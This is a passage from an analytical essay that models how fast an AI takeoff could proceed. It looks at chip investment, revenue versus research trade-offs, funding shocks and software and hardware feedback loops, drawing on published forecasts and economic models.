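The estimate for 2027 makes up over 40% of the spending in this calculation. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the implied gain would be 2.4. Applied to one company at a time, the method gives gains ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

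Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's addition to economic output by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The 50% is an assumption, chosen because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Only the initial gain of 2.7 comes from the investment data, so these results don't show that investors see a one in four chance of the most extreme outcome.

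The initial gain also measures beliefs rather than results. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be caught up in a bubble, or each company could be spending as if it will win most of the market, in which case their total spending would be too high for all of them to profit. Cautious managers could also be spending too little. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

This model is little help in judging the speed of takeoff. Its productivity jumps happen by chance, and more chips don't make the next jump more likely, so it has no investment loop or software loop. "Productivity" here is the value of what AI equipment produces, which can rise because AI gets smarter or because more businesses learn to use the AI they already have. Ordinary sales growth could justify the current spending even if AI never automated its own research.

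In the paper's model, if progress disappoints and there are no further jumps, AI investment settles at $441 billion a year, 60% less than the estimate for 2027. That is still enough to replace equipment as it wears out, so the stock of chips and other equipment stays slightly above its 2027 level.

### Selling AI or using it for research

A developer short of chips has to choose between selling AI services and doing research. In AI 2027, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents serve OpenBrain's customers in 2026 and bring in $45 billion, or roughly $40,000 each. Each chip costs the company about $10,000 a year, so one chip serving customers earns enough to pay for four. Anthropic's ratio appears to be similar, based on its accounts. It earns $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute, so if half its chips serve customers, each of those chips earns about four times its cost.

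Suppose a company has a million chips at the start of takeoff, half for customers and half for research. It could immediately move 400,000 of the chips serving customers to research. Or it could keep them serving customers, earn $16 billion over the year and spend it on 1.6 million more chips for research, which arrive a year later. The same sales would pay for more chips in later years too.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. On that estimate, moving the chips makes research 1.26 times as fast immediately, while selling leaves research at its old speed for a year and then makes it 1.77 times as fast.

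| Research needed, at the original speed | Time if the company moves the chips | Time if the company sells and buys more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| 3 years | 28 months | 26 months |
| 10 years | 95 months | 73 months |

The company should keep the chips if it expects to finish within about 18 months, and sell otherwise. If a rush of buyers doubled the price of new chips, selling would pay off only after 28 months. The example leaves out AI's help with research, which would shorten all of these times and so make the company more inclined to keep its chips. It also leaves out any rise in what customers will pay as the AI improves, which would make the company more inclined to sell.

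OpenBrain behaves like a company that expects a short takeoff. In 2027 each chip serving customers brings in almost $80,000, twice as much as the year before, yet the company cuts the share of its compute that serves customers from 28% to 13% and delays releasing its best models. It can do this partly because its total compute is growing so fast that, even with the smaller share, more chips serve customers at the end of 2027 than in 2026, and revenue triples.

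A real company with enough money from investors faces less of a trade-off between research and sales. It can move its existing chips to research and order new ones at the same time, as long as somebody has chips to sell. But a developer that turned away customers would have to persuade investors that it had a good reason, and its customers might sign long contracts with a competitor. Companies less certain of a short takeoff than OpenBrain would probably keep selling for longer.

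### If the money ran out

A shortage of money would matter most before takeoff, while companies are still buying the chips they need to reach it. A critic of AI 2027 thought that, on some financial projections, full automation of coding might slip from 2028 to the mid-2030s if AI companies failed to achieve it before investors stopped funding them. An AI 2027 forecaster expected a milder slowdown, because AI that was close to automating coding would already bring in a lot of revenue.

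The length of the delay depends on whether spending collapses or only stops growing. In AI 2027, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, and a factor of about 1.4 of that comes from chips getting cheaper. A company with a flat budget would still get the 1.4-fold growth. Suppose it needs 100 times its present effective compute to build a superhuman coder, and its software efficiency triples every year. It would get there in two years with the faster compute growth, and in a little over three with a flat budget. The real delay would be longer because the company would also have fewer chips for software research, but a flat budget would still only postpone the takeoff.

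A collapse would be more serious, and companies' large spending commitments make one easier to imagine. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, 70% of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly over ten years, the contracts would cost $63 billion a year, nearly all of its current annual revenue. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of that revenue, according to Nolan, so losing a few of them could leave a large gap.

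On the other hand, You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for some time if AI stopped improving, because many businesses have yet to adopt the AI that already exists. A temporary stall in research wouldn't necessarily cut off the money for more chips.

Once a takeoff has started, a well-funded company could probably complete it without any revenue if it is short. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale and should have about $200 billion after it. Its total operating costs in the second quarter were about $10.6 billion. That $200 billion would cover costs at that level for almost five years, or the average payments on its compute contracts for about three years. OpenAI spent 2.6 times its revenue in 2025, so it would depend more on investors willing to wait for returns.

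If a developer went bankrupt, the chips it used would still exist. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so nearly all the chips it uses belong to others. Since the owners had already paid for the hardware, they would gain by renting it to new customers at any price above the cost of running it. A surviving competitor might then get more compute for the same money. The bankrupt company's research could still be delayed by months while another company took over its staff and models.

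The chips would wear out eventually. At Wachter and Wachter's rate of 25% a year, a company that bought no replacements would have three-quarters of its chips left after one year and 42% after three. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, research would be about 11% slower after one year than with all the original chips, and 29% slower after three. Part of the 25% accounts for chips becoming outdated rather than breaking, so a company with no newer chips to switch to would lose less.

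If AI software research can sustain a one-year takeoff by itself, losing funding after the start would make little difference. But if software research slows down without more chips, progress depends on buying them, and a company whose investors had left would have to pay for the chips from sales.

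## How much does predicted speed change when each feedback is switched on or off?

In the small model below, only one feedback changes at a time, which isolates the effect of chips or money. Comparing published forecasts can't isolate these effects, because the models behind them differ in too many other ways. The small model's equations come from the research literature, but its inputs are round numbers that make the loops easy to compare, so its dates are illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

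### The model

Suppose AI does all of a company's software research. C is the company's compute and S its software efficiency, and both start at 1. The number of AI researchers the company can run is proportional to C × S, because more chips and better software both make room for more of them. Research effort depends on this AI labour, with a weight of α, and on compute for experiments, with a weight of 1 − α:

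research effort = (C × S)^α × C^(1 − α) = C × S^α

This form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, the middle value that Davidson and Houlden also chose. Putting it into Whitfill and Wu's equation for software progress gives:

growth rate of S = a × C^λ × S^(αλ − β)

Here λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of research. β is how fast ideas get harder to find, and a sets the initial pace.

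In this equation, better software speeds up research by letting the company run more AI researchers, with a strength of αλ. It also slows research down by using up the easier ideas, with a strength of β. The returns to software research are the ratio of these strengths, r = αλ/β.

For the starting pace, a, suppose software efficiency tripled every year when people did the research, a continuous growth rate of 1.1 a year. If AI then makes research five times faster, as in AI 2027's estimate for a superhuman coder, a is 5.5 a year.

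A higher a makes everything happen sooner but can't make a fading loop accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which acceleration depends on whether the feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of research. Acceleration need not begin at any particular level of AI capability in that model, so a large speedup from AI today is compatible with a loop that fades or one that accelerates.

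### Software alone

With compute fixed, C stays at 1. Let d stand for β − αλ, the net drag on research as software improves. Solving the equation gives software efficiency after t years:

S = (1 + 5.5 × d × t)^(1/d)

If r is below 1, d is positive and growth fades. Take λ = 1, β = 1 and α = 0.7, so that r is 0.7 and d is 0.3. After one year:

S = (1 + 1.65)^(1/0.3) ≈ 26

Human researchers would have needed almost three years for a 26-fold gain in software efficiency. But efficiency rises only fivefold in the second year and threefold in the third. After about 2.4 years, it improves more slowly than it did before AI took over, when the company was still adding staff and chips.

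If r is above 1, d is negative and growth accelerates. Take λ = 1.5, β = 1 and α = 0.8, so that r is 1.2 and d is −0.2. The solution becomes:

S = (1 − 1.1 × t)^(−5)

This goes to infinity after 1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.9 years, but real software can't improve forever. Forethought estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and returns would probably get worse well before that. But a takeoff that ends anywhere near those limits would be over before any chips ordered at its start arrived.

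The 0.9 years depends on a high value for λ. With λ at 1.5, doubling both AI labour and compute makes research 2.8 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times at Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.6. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and α is 0.8, r is still 1.2, but the runaway comes after 2.3 years. With all of Davidson and Houlden's median values, which also give an r of 1.2, it comes after 3.6 years. So r determines whether progress accelerates on fixed compute, but forecasters who agree on r can still disagree by years about how long takeoff lasts.

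In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) questions whether equations of this type should produce runaway growth. He points out that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. For an AI company, that time includes training a new model. Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

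If r stays at 1.2 and λ at 1.5, but the AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model finishes training, software efficiency rises about 65-fold in the first year instead of growing without limit. A 1,000-fold improvement takes 17 months, compared with 8 months if every improvement takes effect immediately.

Fixed three-month steps are a pessimistic assumption because some improvements immediately reduce the compute needed to run existing models, and more efficient algorithms could shorten training. Davidson and Houlden found that allowing for training time hardly changed their results. Still, the 0.9-year figure is best treated as the fast extreme.

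Ord thinks such models could underestimate the speed of progress because they treat software progress as growth in the number of AI researchers, with no change in their ability. He therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". AI that also became more intelligent might improve faster, though that is harder to put into an equation.

### Chips that arrive anyway

Now let compute grow at a steady rate g, whatever AI does. If r is below 1, software growth no longer fades away. It settles at the rate where the push from extra compute, λ × g, exactly offsets the drag from harder ideas, which is d times the growth rate of software:

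long-run growth rate of S = λg ÷ (β − αλ)

If compute triples every year (g = 1.1) and r is 0.7, software growth slows from its initial rate of 5.5 a year but never falls below 1.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.7, which is a 39-fold gain every year. Software efficiency rises about 100-fold in the first year, compared with 26-fold on fixed compute.

The long-run rate is so high because AI labour multiplies the effect of each new chip. New chips run more AI researchers and experiments, and the resulting software lets every chip run still more researchers. With this feedback, software efficiency eventually grows at more than three times the growth rate of compute. Slower chip growth reduces software growth in proportion. If compute grew 1.69-fold a year, the rate Dean forecasts for chip production after 2027, software efficiency would eventually rise about sixfold a year.

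A takeoff can therefore fade if compute is fixed but continue at high speed if companies buy the chips they were already planning to buy. The second case doesn't require AI's earnings to rise, as long as someone keeps paying for those chips.

When r is above 1, software progress accelerates even without new chips, but new chips make the runaway happen sooner. If compute triples every year and r is 1.2, the runaway happens after 0.56 years instead of 0.9. Part of that gain again comes from the generous value of λ, which makes research respond more than proportionally to compute.

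### Chips bought with AI's earnings

In the investment loop, the company's revenue depends on its effective compute, and revenue pays for chips:

chips added per year = b × (C × S)^η

If effective compute rises by 1%, revenue rises by η%. The constant b sets how many chips the company can buy at the start. Dividing by C gives:

growth rate of C = b × C^(η − 1) × S^η

With η below 1, this loop fades if software doesn't improve, because the company needs ever more revenue to keep its compute growing at the same rate. Improving software makes up the difference. For compute growth to hold steady, compute has to grow η/(1 − η) times as fast as software efficiency. At that ratio, a 1% rise in software efficiency comes with enough compute to raise the pace of research by λη/(1 − η)%, while the drag lowers it by d%. Progress accelerates if the push is larger than the drag:

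λη > (β − αλ) × (1 − η)

This condition ignores depreciation and applies when r and η are both below 1, so that neither loop would accelerate alone. With λ = β = 1 and α = 0.7, it becomes η > 0.3 × (1 − η), or η above about 0.23. The two loops together then accelerate if a 10% rise in effective compute brings in more than about 2.3% more revenue and the company spends it all on chips at unchanged prices.

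Past growth suggests a much higher η. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier companies' revenue grew four- to fivefold a year. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, η would be between 0.63 and 0.73. This range is probably too high, because some of the revenue came from businesses still learning to use existing AI. A rush for chips would also raise their price, so each dollar of revenue would buy less compute.

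Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why η might fall during a takeoff. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, since algorithms are easier to test than most other work. A company might then have excellent automated researchers but few new services to sell, so its revenue would lag while the software loop kept getting stronger.

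The table compares takeoffs under four assumptions about compute, with η = 0.4. In every row except the first, compute initially grows at a pace that would triple it in a year. In the row with a two-year delay, chips ordered before takeoff keep compute tripling every year for the first two years. After that, deliveries depend on revenue two years earlier.

| Compute | 1,000-fold gain, r = 0.7 | Million-fold gain, r = 0.7 | 1,000-fold gain, r = 1.2 | Million-fold gain, r = 1.2 |
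|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.2 years | 38 years | 8 months | 10 months |
| Triples every year, whatever AI earns | 15 months | 32 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Investment loop, chips arrive after two years | 15 months | 31 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Investment loop, chips arrive at once | 11 months | 17 months | 5 months | 5 months |

The gains are in effective compute. Forethought treats a 1,000-fold gain as equivalent to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a million-fold gain is two such steps.

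With r at 0.7, the planned chips make by far the biggest difference, cutting the time to a 1,000-fold gain from over four years to 15 months. Adding the investment loop with its delay brings the million-fold gain forward by only about a month. With instant delivery, the loop would bring it forward by more than a year. Growth in the model would then run away after just under two years, before the first chips bought with takeoff revenue could actually arrive.

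The delayed loop still has a large effect in the long run. After three years the company has 49 times its original compute, compared with 27 times on the preset path. After four years it has about 370 times, compared with 81. η therefore matters a great deal to anyone who expects a ten-year takeoff. The delay also rules out a literal runaway when r is below 1, for the reason Ord gives: each pass through the loop takes at least two years, however much money it generates.

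With r at 1.2, the software loop finishes before the investment loop can take effect. This result is less secure than it looks in the table, because it depends on how long training takes. If a new model takes three months to train and the company has no new chips, a million-fold gain takes 26 months instead of 10, which is just long enough for chips ordered at the start to arrive.

The model also makes hardware too easy to get, because it leaves out factories, other buyers and rising chip prices. With instant delivery, the company's compute rises almost eightfold in the first year, which no large developer could achieve by ordering new chips. Tripling every year is more realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, though they warn that limits on power, capital or economic growth could slow it. Depreciation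 of 30% a year would matter little while compute was tripling, but much more if spending stalled.

Forethought argues that adding the chip loops to a given takeoff can only speed it up, but that a takeoff that needs those loops to accelerate would probably be less sudden. If progress would fade without them, software must be too weak to accelerate alone. Evidence that a takeoff needs new chips is therefore evidence for a slower one.

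### The chance that each loop accelerates

The small model includes the software and investment loops but leaves out chip technology and chip production. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how likely each technical loop is to keep progress accelerating once AI has fully automated it.

| Loop | Estimated returns (r) | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
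|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% | – |
| Chip technology | About 4 | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% | About 90% |

For software, they use Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, they start with the historical figure, about 5 doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. They count only the 60% of inputs that they attribute to human thinking, which leaves 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also let a company train more capable AI, then reduce it to 4 because easy improvements are running out.

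They argue that r for chip production starts at 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots, or the AI running on the extra chips, also improve robot design, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

The model combines feedback loops by adding their values of r. If each doubling of total research raises software efficiency by 0.7 of a doubling (r = 0.7) and chip performance by 0.4 (r = 0.4), then effective compute, which is the product of the two, rises by 1.1 doublings. AI labour grows with effective compute, so the next doubling of research takes less time than the last. Neither loop could produce this acceleration alone, because each has an r below 1.

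Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give lower combined probabilities than they would if the loops were independent, because the same obstacles could weaken several loops. For example, if research in many fields is already limited by things other than thinking, more intelligence won't speed up software or chip design by much. Their estimate for software and chip technology together is 75%. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be about 83%, even before counting cases where only their sum is above 1.

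They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods than usual. The probabilities are judgements about the estimates in the table, not calculations from them. They give chip technology only a 65% chance, although their central estimate of r is four times the threshold, partly because they defer to experts who think current chip technology is near its limits. The note also leaves out regulation and other human decisions that could slow AI down.

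The loops they consider most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. They estimate the probability that each improvement comes faster than the last, which can be true even if a loop's first doubling takes years. Their 90% for all three loops is therefore compatible with a long takeoff, and their 50% for software is more relevant to whether takeoff could last a year.

### A model of the whole economy

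The rough note drew on mathematical work that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden were preparing. The finished paper, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models several research sectors and the wider economy, and finds that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are stronger than diminishing returns to ideas. As in the small model, the two loops together can make growth accelerate even if each would fade on its own.

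*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) applies this condition to data, using labour's share of income, the rate at which ideas get harder to find in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. They find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating hardware research has a much larger effect than automating the production of ordinary goods, because past research on chips has been so productive.

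The 13 per cent figure is surprisingly low, and it depends on an assumption about bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' basic model combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the tasks still left to people never cap output. They think such bottlenecks are important in practice, but they show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on how quickly AI automates more tasks rather than how many it has already automated.

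We also can't infer much about timing from an economy passing the threshold, since one only just above it could take many decades to reach the runaway. In their illustrative simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector, and output runs away within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, so six years isn't a central forecast. It is also compatible with a one-year takeoff in AI 2027, since an AI company could build superintelligence long before the economy's output had changed much.

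### Are today's loops strong enough?

Rather than assume that AI does all the research, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loops are already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The strength of the software loop is the product of three numbers:

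loop strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points to a model's score, so the loop has a strength above 1 if one more point raises research effort by about 15%. Anthropic would have reached that level if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, had made its research 15% more productive.

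There is little direct evidence for that number. Cunningham and colleagues start with Anthropic's engineers, who reported that AI made them four times as productive. They compare this with early 2025, when AI's benefit was not clearly above zero and the best Claude model scored 16 points less. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, and the strength of the loop is:

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

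If software efficiency tripled, the better AI would raise research effort about 1.9-fold. But research effort has to triple for the next tripling to come as quickly as the last. On this estimate, AI progress would slow down if staff and compute stopped growing.

The estimate could be too high, because engineers' labour is only one input to research and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely exaggerated. It could be too low, because it averages over 16 points and AI's usefulness has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the estimate would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Two of the paper's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

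Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that includes economic loops, but they haven't yet estimated it. The condition adds up the strengths of three loops: the software loop, one in which higher output pays for training compute and data, and one in which higher output pays for experiments and AI researchers. In their paper, "output" can mean a single company's revenue, so a rough estimate is possible.

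They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing much faster. The index rises 15 points a year, so threefold growth means about 7% more revenue per point. They also assume compute raises the index as much as better algorithms do. The loop through training compute then has a strength of 0.073 × 6.5 ≈ 0.48. Adding the 0.56 from software gives 1.04, just over the threshold, before counting the money spent on data, experiments and AI researchers. If revenue instead grew tenfold for every 15 points, the AI Futures Project's ratio, the total would be about 1.6.

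So including AI's earnings could reverse the conclusion that today's loops are too weak. But this sum is even less certain than the 0.56, because it treats all revenue growth as an effect of better AI and assumes that compute purchases rise in step with revenue while chip prices stay the same. It also omits outside investment, which can grow faster or slower than sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies have financed their spending largely from such investment.

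The total of 1.04 also doesn't account for delays. A total just above 1 means that each round of progress is slightly faster than the last, but every round that depends on newly ordered chips has to wait for them to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the software loop partly because they expect larger economic loops to be slower.
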